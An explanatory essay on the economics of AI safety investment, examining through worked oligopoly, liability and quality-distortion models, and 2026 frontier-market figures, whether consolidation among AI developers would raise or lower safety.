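# Market power, monopoly rents and incentives to invest in AI safety

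## What does it mean to ask whether monopoly makes AI safer?

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the cost of producing one more unit without losing all its customers. Economists have long studied its effects on prices and on quality, which includes safety. Those effects matter for artificial intelligence because only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest current capability. Mergers, exits or the dominance of one firm could reduce their number further, which economists call consolidation. People disagree about whether the remaining developers would then invest more or less in safety. Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff time or earlier release that a developer gives up to lower the chance or size of harm from its systems.

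Some argue that competition forces developers to cut corners. A company that spends an extra six months on testing loses six months to a competitor that doesn't, so it tests less than it would like to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build better AI. On this view, a developer without close rivals could be careful without falling behind.

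The other camp holds that a firm without rivals has no reason to be careful, because its customers have nowhere else to go and it loses few sales through carelessness. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, repeat the classical charge that monopolies raise prices and lower quality, although they doubt that AI is heading for monopoly.

Both camps could be right, because they are often talking about different kinds of safety.

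### A few terms from economics

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. If a developer spends $3 billion a year on training models, including the return its investors require, and $2 a month to serve each customer, its marginal cost is $2 per customer per month. The $3 billion is a fixed cost because it doesn't change with the number of customers.

Under perfect competition, many firms sell the same thing, none can influence the price, and the price falls to marginal cost. At a price of $2, the developer in the example never recovers its $3 billion, so perfect competition cannot last in an industry with costs like these. If the developer sells a billion customer-months a year, it needs to charge $5 to break even.

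A monopoly is a market with one seller. A monopolist might charge $8 and lose a fifth of its sales. Revenue is then $6.4 billion, serving the remaining customers costs $1.6 billion, and training costs $3 billion. The remaining $1.8 billion is rent, which is profit above what the firm needs to stay in business. At $5, the price was already well above marginal cost, but the rent was zero. A firm can therefore have market power without earning rent from it, which matters for any argument in which rent pays for safety.

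An oligopoly, which lies in between, is a market with a few sellers, each large enough that its choices change what the others earn. Economists usually analyse oligopolies by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's choice is its best option given what the others have chosen.

To illustrate the first camp's argument, suppose two developers are each deciding whether to test a new model for six months or release it now. If both test, each earns $5 billion. If both release now, each earns $3 billion, because the product is worse and demand falls. If only one releases now, it earns $7 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Whatever the other firm does, releasing now earns more (7 against 5, or 3 against 2), so the only equilibrium is that both release now, and both earn less than if they had tested. A single owner of both firms would compare their combined profits, which are $10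 billion if both test, $9 billion if only one does and $6 billion if neither does, and would have both test.

The result changes if buyers can tell which models are untested and avoid them. If only one firm tests, it now earns $6 billion and its rival earns only $4 billion, with the other payoffs as before. Each firm then earns more by testing, whatever its rival does, so both test without a merger. The number of firms is the same in both versions, which differ in whether customers can see safety and care about it.

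### Four things that "more safety" can mean

People who say that consolidation would bring more safety, or less, may have any of these in mind:

- total industry spending on safety
- the share of a firm's resources that goes to safety
- the safety of the product that reaches the world
- slower development of more capable systems

These can diverge as soon as firms merge. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year, $2 billion on safety and $8 billion on capability. The yearly chance of a serious failure in a developer's system is 8% with no safety spending, and it halves with every $1 billion a year the developer spends on safety. A single firm must spend $36 billion on capability to reach some target level.

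The two firms merge and stop paying for everything twice. The merged firm's budget is $12 billion, including $3 billion for safety, if it keeps up its effort, and $8 billion, including $2 billion for safety, if it eases off.

| | Two rivals | Merged, still pushing | Merged, at ease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total safety spending per year | $4bn | $3bn | $2bn |
| Safety share of budget | 20% | 25% | 25% |
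| Yearly chance that a given system fails | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Years to the target capability | 4.5 | 4 | 6 |

Total spending falls and the share rises after either merger, so both mergers look bad for safety if judged only by the total and good if judged only by the share. The firm that keeps pushing makes a safer product and reaches the target half a year sooner, while the firm at ease makes a product exactly as safe as before and takes a year and a half longer. The numbers are invented, and other numbers would give other patterns, but the example shows that none of the four measures can substitute for the rest.

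Which of the four measures deserves attention depends on how safety work operates. Total spending matters a good deal if developers publish their methods, because a discovery at one firm then protects the systems of all. It matters less if each firm mostly repeats its rivals' tests on its own models, because much of the spending is then duplication and losing it does little harm. Slower development helps only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer and no other developer takes the lead meanwhile. Safety's share of the budget seems the least informative of the four, since it rises when a firm cuts everything except safety. It is also an easy figure for a company to quote about itself.

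### Safety for customers and safety for everyone else

The table hides a further question: safe for whom? A buyer cares about the system he uses, which in the two-rival case fails with a chance of 2% a year. A bystander cares whether any system fails. With two systems that fail independently, the chance that at least one does is nearly 4%. After the merger into a firm at ease, the buyer's risk is still 2% and the bystander's has fallen from nearly 4% to 2%. (If harm grows with the number of users, the gain disappears, because one failure now reaches twice as many people. For a catastrophe that would be total wherever it started, the gain is real.)

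Customer-valued safety is safety that buyers notice and will pay for. If a coding assistant deletes a client's database, its developer loses the client, provided the client can switch to another assistant. Competition therefore plausibly improves this kind of safety, while a monopolist can neglect it and lose fewer customers.

External harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and the firm does not pay for it unless law or conscience makes it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital was never the developer's customer, and the criminal is satisfied with the product. Competition for customers does not protect the hospital, and could make things worse if some buyers prefer a model that refuses less. Conscience may help. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation,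 it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. However, a duty to balance these interests does not specify how much weight each gets.

A shared hazard is a risk of catastrophe that would strike every developer, whichever one caused it. Critics of the industry are no longer the only ones to raise this idea. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warns prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. A developer has a selfish reason to prevent such an event, since it would suffer along with everyone else, but that reason is too small. Suppose three developers are worth $1 trillion each, and a safety measure costing $2 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The measure would save the firm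 that pays for it only $1 billion in expected value, so the firm would decline, even though the three together would save $3 billion. If all three merged and their values simply added up, the merged firm would buy the measure. But it would still ignore the loss to the rest of humanity, which is by far the largest part of the total.

So a merger can weaken a firm's motive to invest in the safety its customers value while strengthening its motive to guard against a shared hazard. The two kinds of work overlap. For example, an agent that reliably stays within its permissions benefits both the client and strangers whose servers it might otherwise access. How much safety work overlaps in this way is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about monopoly depends on the answer.

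### The frontier market in late 2026

Frontier AI is currently an oligopoly with close competition at the top. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI as the leading firms. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on one capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 close behind. By December 3, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time.

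Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and was selling at a rate of about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Part of the gap comes from accounting. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100, while OpenAI, for certain partners, records only its own share (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). OpenAI's figure was about $70 billion when counted roughly in Anthropic's way.

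Rents are hard to find so far. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. People investing at this stage are presumably paying for rents they expect later.

AI's cost structure is the main reason to expect consolidation. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a low variable cost to run it. One trained model can also serve many industries, so a firm that has one can enter new lines of business cheaply. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market at lower cost than two could. In the earlier example, serving the same customers requires $3 billion in training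 costs with one firm and $6 billion with two.

Korinek and Vipra see a growing push toward concentration, because rising training costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. If buyers pay $90 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each firm $30 billion, there is room for three firms. If that cost doubles and the market doesn't grow, there is room for only one. The market has been growing very fast, though. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or expected profits would rise faster, and the question still seems open. The market had also changed since their first draft, which described GPT-4 as far in the lead in September 2023.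 By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed it, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

Describing AI as having a "low variable cost" needs some care in 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. The research firm Sacra points out that this sum includes more than the cost of serving customers, so we can't infer the marginal cost from it. Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, also use more computing power than the company's other products. But some of Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Until that capacity is full, running the model for one more customer costs the company little, which gives it a strong incentive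 to cut prices.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. By Raschka's measure, on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the task, and Barry found a longer one for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If only one developer remained at the frontier and followers stayed this close, its monopoly would cover roughly the latest three to seven months of progress, and buyers content with an older model could still go elsewhere.

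## Does market structure affect product safety at all?

In the standard economic model of product safety, a monopolist, a few large rivals and many small firms all choose the same level of safety. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) reviews the model and this central result, which conflicts with both camps' assumption that the number of competitors changes how careful a firm is. The result depends on strict assumptions, and relaxing them one at a time shows how market structure could matter.

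### Why a monopolist might be as careful as anyone else

The model assumes that buyers can see how careful a firm is and know the risk as well as the firm does. All harm falls on buyers, and both the harm and the cost of care are proportional to the number of units sold.

Let x be the amount a firm spends on care for each unit, c(x) the cost of making the unit, including care, and h(x) the expected harm to its buyer (the chance of an accident times the damage it does). More care raises c and lowers h. A buyer who would pay v for a perfectly safe unit will pay only v − h(x) for a real one, so the firm's profit on the unit is v − h(x) − c(x). If the law made the firm compensate buyers in full, they would pay v and the firm would pay h(x) in damages, which leaves the same profit. Either way, the firm maximizes profit by minimizing c(x) + h(x), and the best x doesn't depend on how many units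 it sells.

Suppose that spending x dollars on care per unit makes the unit's production cost c = 10 + x dollars and its expected harm h = 16/x dollars. One more dollar of care prevents 16/x² dollars of harm, so extra care is worth its cost until x = 4. A unit then costs $14 to make and does $4 of expected harm, for a total of $18. Suppose also that buyers would take Q million perfectly safe units at a price of 30 − Q dollars. Under perfect competition, firms sell 12 million units at $14 each. A monopolist sells 6 million at $20 each and makes $36 million, but it also sets x at 4. If it cut x to 2, it would save $2 a unit, but expected harm would rise from $4 to $8 and buyers would pay $4 less.

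A monopolist's customers can refuse to pay as much for a riskier product, even if they can't switch to a competitor. This is a partial answer to people who expect a monopolist to be careless about safety. The argument requires every buyer to value safety equally, and it can fail if they don't.

If the model is right, competition authorities can ignore safety, and courts that rule on unsafe products can ignore how many firms sell them. Daughety and Reinganum call this policy separability.

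### When harm grows faster than use

In the traditional model, the tenth serving of a food is as risky as the first. Daughety and Reinganum instead model cumulative harm, in which the risk per unit rises with the amount consumed, as it can with drugs and contaminated food.

Suppose that expected harm per unit is (16/x) × (q/6), where q is how many million units a fixed group of buyers takes from one firm, and that the firm must compensate them in full. A monopolist selling 6 million units still chooses x = 4, and expected harm is $4 per unit. If three rivals sell 3 million units each, each chooses x = 2.8, and expected harm is $2.80 per unit. Customers are safer with the rivals, even though each rival takes less care than the monopolist, because the customers spread their consumption over three separate sources of risk.

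That protection disappears if the harm accumulates across products, as mercury does for someone who eats several kinds of fish. In Daughety and Reinganum's model of this case, total expected harm does not depend on the number of firms.

AI may lie between these cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it, and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. Having several developers therefore reduces this risk only to the extent that their models fail in different ways.

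### Safety as a fixed cost

Daughety and Reinganum's other change concerns the cost of care, and it matters more for AI. A stronger bumper costs money on every car, but a company pays to invent the airbag only once. Their earlier survey, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2010), gives the example of new drugs, which took an average of 7.5 years to get through clinical trials and approval. Developing one cost more than $800 million, much of it for testing.

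AI developers have both kinds of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filters on a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power, and this cost grows with use. The traditional result could still hold for filters. But research into training safer models, and most testing before release, costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion.

Now let x be a firm's total spending on safety research, in millions of dollars, with expected harm per unit still at 16/x dollars. A firm that sells q million units minimises x + 16q/x. Another million dollars of research prevents 16q/x² million dollars of harm, so the firm stops at x = 4√q, where the two are equal. Safety spending now rises with sales, because each dollar of research protects every unit the firm sells. Under this scale effect, a firm with four times the sales spends twice as much.

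The sales figures in the table come from the earlier example, in which three rivals that take each other into account when setting output would each sell 3 million units.

| | Units per firm | Safety spending per firm | Total safety spending | Expected harm per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monopolist | 6m | $9.8m | $9.8m | $1.63 |
| Three rivals | 3m | $6.9m | $20.8m | $2.31 |
| One firm serving the efficient 12m | 12m | $13.9m | $13.9m | $1.15 |

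If the three rivals merged into the monopolist, total safety spending would fall by more than half, yet expected harm per unit would fall by almost 30%. Each rival had been paying separately for the same research. So consolidation can make each product safer while the industry spends less on safety.

The merged firm's market power offsets part of the safety gain from combining the two firms' sales. If the firm still sold all 9 million units, it would spend $12 million on safety. Because it raises its price and sells only 6 million, it has fewer units over which to spread the cost of research, and it spends $9.8 million.

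Rivals could end the duplication without merging by sharing their research, but sharing alone would not make their products safer. If every finding were free to all three firms, each would still compare the cost of research with the harm from its own 3 million units, so they would stop when their combined spending reached $6.9 million. They would spend two-thirds less than before for the same level of safety. To make their products safer, they would have to agree on a joint budget.

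Other models also produce the scale effect. *Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024) assumes that the cost of safety rises with the square of the safety level, which makes each firm's safety directly proportional to its output. A merger then raises the output and safety of every remaining firm, while the industry's total output falls. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the return on a model provider's safety investment grows with the number of firms the provider serves.

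It is unclear how much duplication a merger of AI developers would end. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It points out that a merger would leave fewer systems to protect from theft and attack, but not necessarily fewer components. A merged developer that kept all its predecessors' data centres would still have to guard each of them.

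### What rivals add

The formula x = 4√q leaves out one reason to invest in safety, which is to take sales from competitors. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, the 2006 article behind Daughety and Reinganum's fixed-cost analysis, includes it. Firms in the article's model choose how much to invest in safety, see what the others have chosen, and then decide how much to sell. A firm that makes its product safer sells more. Its rivals respond by selling less, which raises the price the safer firm can charge. Daughety and Reinganum call this the business-stealing effect.

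If the three firms in the example sell products that are identical apart from safety, business stealing multiplies the return on safety research by 1.5. With sales of 3 million units, each firm spends $8.5 million instead of $6.9 million. That is still less than the monopolist's $9.8 million, and throughout the model a firm with rivals spends less than a monopolist would. Adding firms always lowers safety spending per firm. Making the products more alike lowers it at first, because each firm sells less, but eventually raises it, because customers switch more readily to the safer product.

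Firms that spend less on safety than a monopolist may still spend enough, or even too much. Daughety and Reinganum compare firms' choices with those of a planner who can set safety levels but must leave output to the market. In the example, the monopolist spends less than the $12 million the planner would choose. Two firms selling 4 million units each would spend $9.2 million apiece, exactly what the planner would choose. Three firms would each spend $8.5 million, more than the planner's $7.7 million, because a firm gains when it takes a customer from a rival but society does not.

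According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, theory and evidence from other industries show that firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. The report acknowledged that direct studies of AI were lacking. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, safety costs are fixed, yet firms over-invest if enough of them sell close substitutes to buyers who can judge safety. Fixed costs and competition are therefore not enough to establish the common claim that firms will under-invest.

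The model assumes that firms compete by choosing quantities. If they choose prices instead, rivals respond to a safer product by cutting their prices, which reduces the reward for improving safety. Daughety and Reinganum think under-investment may be even more likely in that case. AI developers set prices, so the business-stealing effect is probably weaker for them than these figures suggest.

### Buyers who cannot judge safety

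All of this assumes that buyers can tell how safe a product is. AI developers know what problems arose in training and how their models performed on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds they keep much of this information to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, finds that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored above average, so their customers may be better informed than others.

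Theory gives a reason to expect more openness. If a firm can prove its product's safety at no cost, the safest firm will do so, then the next safest, until buyers assume the worst of any firm that stays silent. But according to the 2026 report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Buyers could instead wait to see which systems fail, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that this exposes them to failures that may be irreversible.

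Poor information lowers safety, but it doesn't automatically make the number of firms matter. Return to the first example, in which care costs money on every unit, and suppose that the firm pays no compensation and buyers perceive only a quarter of the risk. The firm now minimises 10 + x + 4/x and chooses x = 2 instead of 4, whether it is a monopolist or one of many. (Buyers who exaggerate a risk push safety too high. Cosnita-Langlais and colleagues give vaccines as an example, although they think underestimation is more common in many industries.)

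If buyers can't observe at all how much care a firm takes, the price doesn't depend on it, and without liability every firm takes the minimum. Competition doesn't help, because customers can't switch to a safer product if they can't identify it. The scale effect also disappears, because safety research that doesn't raise the price adds no revenue, however many units a firm sells.

Consolidation can improve safety when buyers know only the industry's average safety. Daughety and Reinganum describe such a model by Baniak, Grajzl and Guse, in which each firm's care improves a reputation that all the firms share. With three equal firms in the example, each gets a third of the reward for its own care and chooses x = 2.3. A monopolist makes all of the industry's products, so it gets the full reward and chooses x = 4.

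### Harm to people outside the sale

The traditional model also assumes that only buyers get hurt. Suppose each unit in the first example also does 20/x dollars of expected harm to strangers, which the firm doesn't pay for. The best level of care is now x = 6, but a monopolist and competitive firms would both still choose 4. Strangers then suffer $5 of expected harm per unit, or $60 million a year if competitive firms sell 12 million units and $30 million if a monopolist sells 6 million. The monopolist does less harm only because it sells less. If the danger came from a developer's internal use of a model, lower sales would not reduce it.

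When safety is a fixed cost, the scale effect can protect strangers too, but only through measures that also protect customers. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a petrol station's underground tank. Thicker walls keep petrol out of the neighbours' water but do little for motorists, so a company that doesn't have to pay for leaks gains almost nothing from them, however much petrol it sells.

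Safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon are similar, since most of the people they protect are not customers. Selling to more customers adds little to a developer's return on such safeguards, so the scale effect gives a merged developer little reason to spend more on them.

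## Does a monopolist supply too little quality?

In the standard model, a monopolist takes proper care because every buyer would pay the same extra amount for a safer product. But a hospital that runs its records through an AI system has more to lose from an error than a student who uses the system for homework. When buyers value safety differently, a monopolist can supply too little or too much of it, depending on which buyers are closest to giving up the product.

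Spence (1975) and Sheshinski (1976) answered this question for quality in general. Sheshinski's examples of quality include the speed, frequency and safety of transport.

### The buyer who might walk away

Line up the buyers by how much they would pay, keenest first, and let P(x, s) be what the buyer in position x would pay for a product of quality s. A firm that sells Q units at a single price can charge only what the last of its buyers, the marginal buyer, will accept. If it improves the product slightly, it can raise the price by whatever the improvement is worth to that buyer, and it collects the increase on all Q units. With total cost C, the monopolist improves quality until

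Q × ∂P(Q, s)/∂s = ∂C/∂s.

A planner who wants the largest total benefit, net of cost, adds up what the improvement is worth to each buyer, and stops where

∫ ∂P(x, s)/∂s dx = ∂C/∂s, with x running from 0 to Q.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare divide both conditions by Q, which turns the left-hand sides into the marginal buyer's valuation of extra quality and the average buyer's. These valuations are the same in the standard model, where all buyers value safety equally.

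Suppose the price is P = s(1 − Q), where s is quality and Q is the share of potential buyers who buy. Developing the product costs s²/2, and copies cost nothing. The monopolist sells to half the market. Its marginal buyer values each extra unit of quality at 1/2, so its return per unit of quality is 1/2 × 1/2, and it chooses s = 1/4. Its average customer values each extra unit at 3/4, so a planner would choose s = 3/8 at the same output. A planner who also controlled output would serve everyone and choose s = 1/2. Half of the monopolist's shortfall from 1/2 therefore comes from basing quality on the marginal buyer's valuation instead of the average customer's, and the other half comes from selling too little (the scale effect).

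Now suppose that P = 1 − Q + sQ, with s below 1. The keenest buyers would pay about 1 whatever the quality, and less keen buyers care more about quality. If the firm sells to half the market, the marginal buyer values extra quality at 1/2 and the average customer at only 1/4. At that output, with the same development cost, the monopolist would choose s = 1/4 and the planner s = 1/8. Safety could well work like this for a new technology, if enthusiasts buy it whatever the risks and the firm has to reassure everyone else.

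The overall comparison also depends on costs. If demand is again P = s(1 − Q) but quality costs s²/2 on every unit, the monopolist sells to a third of the market at quality 2/3, while the best outcome would serve two-thirds of the market at the same quality. The monopolist still chooses quality to suit its marginal buyer, but because it sells so little, that buyer values quality highly, and the two errors cancel in their effect on quality. *Examining Quality Distortion* (Sibly 2006) separates the two effects in general, distinguishing the monopolist's restriction of output from its distortion of the balance between quantity and quality. These effects can push quality in opposite directions, an ambiguity that led Spence to call his own results "somewhat discouraging".

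A regulator can't settle the matter by looking at prices. Spence points out that prices carry no information about how much quality is worth to buyers who would have bought anyway, and the regulator needs the average over everyone. (He thought that regulating the firm's rate of return might have attractions here.)

### Making the cheap version worse

So far the monopolist has sold one version to everybody. In Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), it can sell a range of versions but can't tell which buyers care most about quality.

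Suppose one buyer would pay $2 per unit of quality and another $3, and a product of quality s costs s²/2 dollars to make. The efficient quality is 2 for the first buyer and 3 for the second. If the monopolist sells the cheaper version for $4, its full value to the first buyer, the second buyer would gain $2 by buying it. The monopolist therefore can't charge more than $7 for the better version, which is worth $9 to the second buyer, and its profit is $4.50. If it cuts the cheaper version to quality 1 and sells it for $2, the second buyer would gain only $1 by buying it, so the monopolist can charge $8 for the better version and raise its profit to $5.

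The monopolist makes the cheap version worse so that keen buyers, who would pay more, won't settle for it. How much worse depends on the mix of buyers. If there were two keen buyers for every less keen one, the monopolist would do best to stop serving the less keen buyers altogether. If the less keen greatly outnumbered the keen, it would barely lower the cheap version's quality.

Mussa and Rosen extend the argument to a continuous range of buyers. Let θ be what a buyer would pay per unit of quality, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A unit of quality s still costs s²/2 to make. Competitive firms sell each version at cost, and each buyer picks s = θ, which is efficient. When a monopolist offers slightly more quality to buyers of type θ, it can charge them θ more per unit of quality, but it must cut the price for all buyers with higher θ, who make up a share 1 − θ of the market. The net gain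 is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1. Setting this equal to the marginal cost of quality, s, gives s = 2θ − 1.

| Buyer's θ | Under competition | Under monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | quality 0.4, price 0.08 | buys nothing |
| 0.6 | quality 0.6, price 0.18 | quality 0.2, price 0.11 |
| 0.8 | quality 0.8, price 0.32 | quality 0.6, price 0.39 |
| 1 | quality 1, price 0.50 | quality 1, price 0.75 |

Only the buyer who values quality most gets the efficient level, and that buyer pays 50% more than under competition. The buyer at 0.8 pays more than under competition for a worse product, and the lower half of the market gets nothing. If quality here means safety, many of a monopolist's customers get less safety than they would willingly pay for at cost.

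The pattern is less certain when buyers also choose how much to buy. Sibly shows that less keen buyers may then get too much quality relative to quantity.

American cable television provides some evidence that competition raises quality. *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets* (Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, 2019) estimates that between 1997 and 2006 cable companies' quality was 23% to 55% above the social optimum, and their prices 33% to 74% above it. The paper attributes the excess quality to competition from high-end satellite services. Its simulation suggests that without satellite, the cable monopolists would have degraded quality, as Mussa and Rosen's theory predicts, although television channels are very different from AI safety. The study also shows that competition can raise quality too far, since the average customer would have been better off with a smaller, lower-quality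 bundle at a lower price.

### Free and paid versions of the same model

In Mussa and Rosen's model, higher-quality units cost more to make. But a software firm that has developed its best version can copy it, or switch off some of its features, for almost nothing. Dall'Ara and Sartori's *Screening in digital monopolies* (2026) models a monopolist whose costs depend only on the quality of its best version.

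Efficiency then requires giving everyone the best version, since withholding it from anyone saves nothing. The monopolist develops a best version that isn't good enough, and it may also sell degraded copies to buyers who value quality less. If each buyer's valuation rises in proportion to quality, degraded copies add no profit. The model then reduces to the first example above, where the best version has quality 1/4 instead of 1/2 and half the market is not served. Degraded copies raise profit when everyone wants a basic level of quality but buyers differ more in how much they value the extras.

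Dall'Ara and Sartori illustrate this with buyers who value quality q at √q + θq, where θ again runs evenly from 0 to 1 and the best version costs q²/2 to develop. The efficient policy is to develop quality 1 and give it to everyone. The monopolist develops about 0.65. It sells that to the keenest 81% of buyers and sells degraded copies, with qualities down to 0.25, to the rest. A ban on degraded copies would lower the best version slightly, to 0.63, but everyone would get it. (With other demand curves, a ban can leave the least keen buyers with nothing.)

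Competition changes both the best and the worst quality on offer. Suppose that several firms each pay to develop a best version and then compete on price. Any quality that two firms can supply becomes free, so the leader earns money only on quality its rivals can't match. A firm that expects to come second does better not to invest. In one equilibrium, a single firm invests and the outcome is the same as under monopoly. In the others, firms choose their investment at random, as bidders might in an auction where losers also pay. When two firms do this in the example, the better firm's best version has a median quality of about 0.51, compared with 0.65 for the monopolist's. But buyers can get the other firm's best version free, and there is a 56% chance that it is better than the worst version the monopolist would have sold.

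This is a reason to expect better free AI models, but somewhat weaker frontier models, when several developers are closely matched. Whether buyers gain overall depends on how development costs change with quality. Dall'Ara and Sartori find that monopoly can be better for buyers when costs rise steeply with quality, and that two firms can be better when costs are nearly fixed.

The theory only partly fits AI, because running a model uses computing power. A developer that gives free users a smaller model or less computing time may simply be saving money. The theory fits better where a protection costs almost nothing to leave on. Even then, a developer can sell upgrades only by withholding something customers would pay for. It might reserve its most reliable version for paying customers, if they value reliability enough to upgrade. But removing a safeguard against weapons development from the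 free version would sell few, if any, upgrades, since hardly anyone would pay to get it back.

### Two firms that keep their distance

Another reason for a duopolist to sell a worse product is to avoid a price war. Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers agree on which is better but value the difference by different amounts. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) analyses firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose quality, then set prices. Production is free, and quality has a maximum. If two firms choose the same quality, each undercuts the other until the price is zero, so one chooses the maximum quality and the other chooses a lower one.

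For example, suppose buyers' incomes are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and the product multiplies the value of the income a buyer has left after paying for it. The multiplier is 1 without the product and 2 with the best product possible. The leading firm chooses 2, and the other firm earns the most by choosing 1.25. The leader then earns 1.04 and the weaker firm 0.07. If the weaker firm improved its product to 1.8 at no cost, its own profit would fall to 0.01 and the leader's to 0.28, because the products would be more alike and buyers would choose between them more on price.

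This arrangement fails with three firms. Whichever firm had the lowest quality would sell nothing, so all three raise quality to the ceiling, the price falls to zero, and nobody makes a profit. A third firm that expects this won't pay even a small cost to enter. The limit of two comes from the assumed range of incomes, and a wider range leaves room for more firms. If three firms were already in the market, a merger of two would allow one of the remaining firms to sell a worse product at a profit. The AI frontier in late 2026 looks somewhat like the three-firm case, with three developers close together near the top and little profit, but the resemblance may not mean much because AI developers pay billions for quality and the firms in Shaked and Sutton's model pay nothing.

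Baumann, Friehe and Rasch (2015), in *The Influence of Product Liability on Vertical Product Differentiation*, apply the idea to safety. Two firms each choose a safety level x, which all buyers can see, and then set prices. The product causes an accident with probability 1 − x, and a unit costs ax²/2 to make. Buyers differ in how much an accident would harm them, with harm spread evenly between h and h + 1. The efficient pair of safety levels is (4h + 1)/(4a) for the half of buyers with less to lose and (4h + 3)/(4a) for the other half. Without liability, the firms choose (4h − 1)/(4a) and (4h + 5)/(4a), so the less safe product is below its efficient level by 1/(2a) and the safer one is above its efficient level by the same amount.

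With h = 1 and a = 2.5, values that Baumann and colleagues use for illustration, the safety levels are:

| | Less safe product | Safer product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two firms, no liability | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Two firms, liable for half the harm | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Without liability, the average safety level is 0.6, which is the efficient level. Expected harm is slightly below the efficient level because the people with the most to lose buy the safer product. The waste comes from the safer firm's spending to differentiate itself from its rival. Liability makes both products safer and narrows the safety gap between them, but it pushes the safer one further above the efficient level. It also raises the less safe product's market share from 50% to 62.5%, because buyers who expect compensation worry less about accidents.

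Suppose a monopolist sells one version to the same buyers, and the product is valuable enough that the monopolist wants to keep them all. The buyer with the most to lose from an accident would be the first to leave, so the monopolist sets safety to suit that buyer and chooses x = 0.8, which is above the best single level for the group, 0.6. The marginal buyer here cares most about quality, so a merger of the two firms would produce a product safer than the average of their separate products. The result would reverse if the buyers with the most to lose were also the most committed users, as a hospital that can no longer run without its AI system might be.

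### Safety that no buyer pays for

Buyers sometimes value a protection without paying more for the product that has it. *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) gives the example of water pressure. Households like to know that the pressure is high enough to fight a fire, but this doesn't make them use more water. A monopoly water company can't earn anything from that benefit, so under common assumptions about cost it supplies less pressure than is efficient.

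The people who benefit from reducing external harm aren't customers. In the first example, the monopolist chose quality 1/4 and a planner would have chosen 3/8 at the same output. If each unit of quality also spares strangers harm worth 1/4, the planner's choice rises to 5/8. The monopolist's choice stays at 1/4, because neither the marginal buyer's valuation nor the average buyer's includes the harm to strangers. A regulator who surveyed every customer, as Spence's analysis suggests, would still arrive at 3/8.

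Baumann and colleagues leave harm to third parties out of their model. If each accident also does 0.5 of harm to third parties, the efficient safety levels rise from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.9. The safer firm's level of 0.9, which seemed too high without this harm, is now efficient, while the other firm's 0.3 is too low by 0.4 instead of 0.2. The best single level rises to 0.8, which the monopolist had already chosen to keep its most worried customer.

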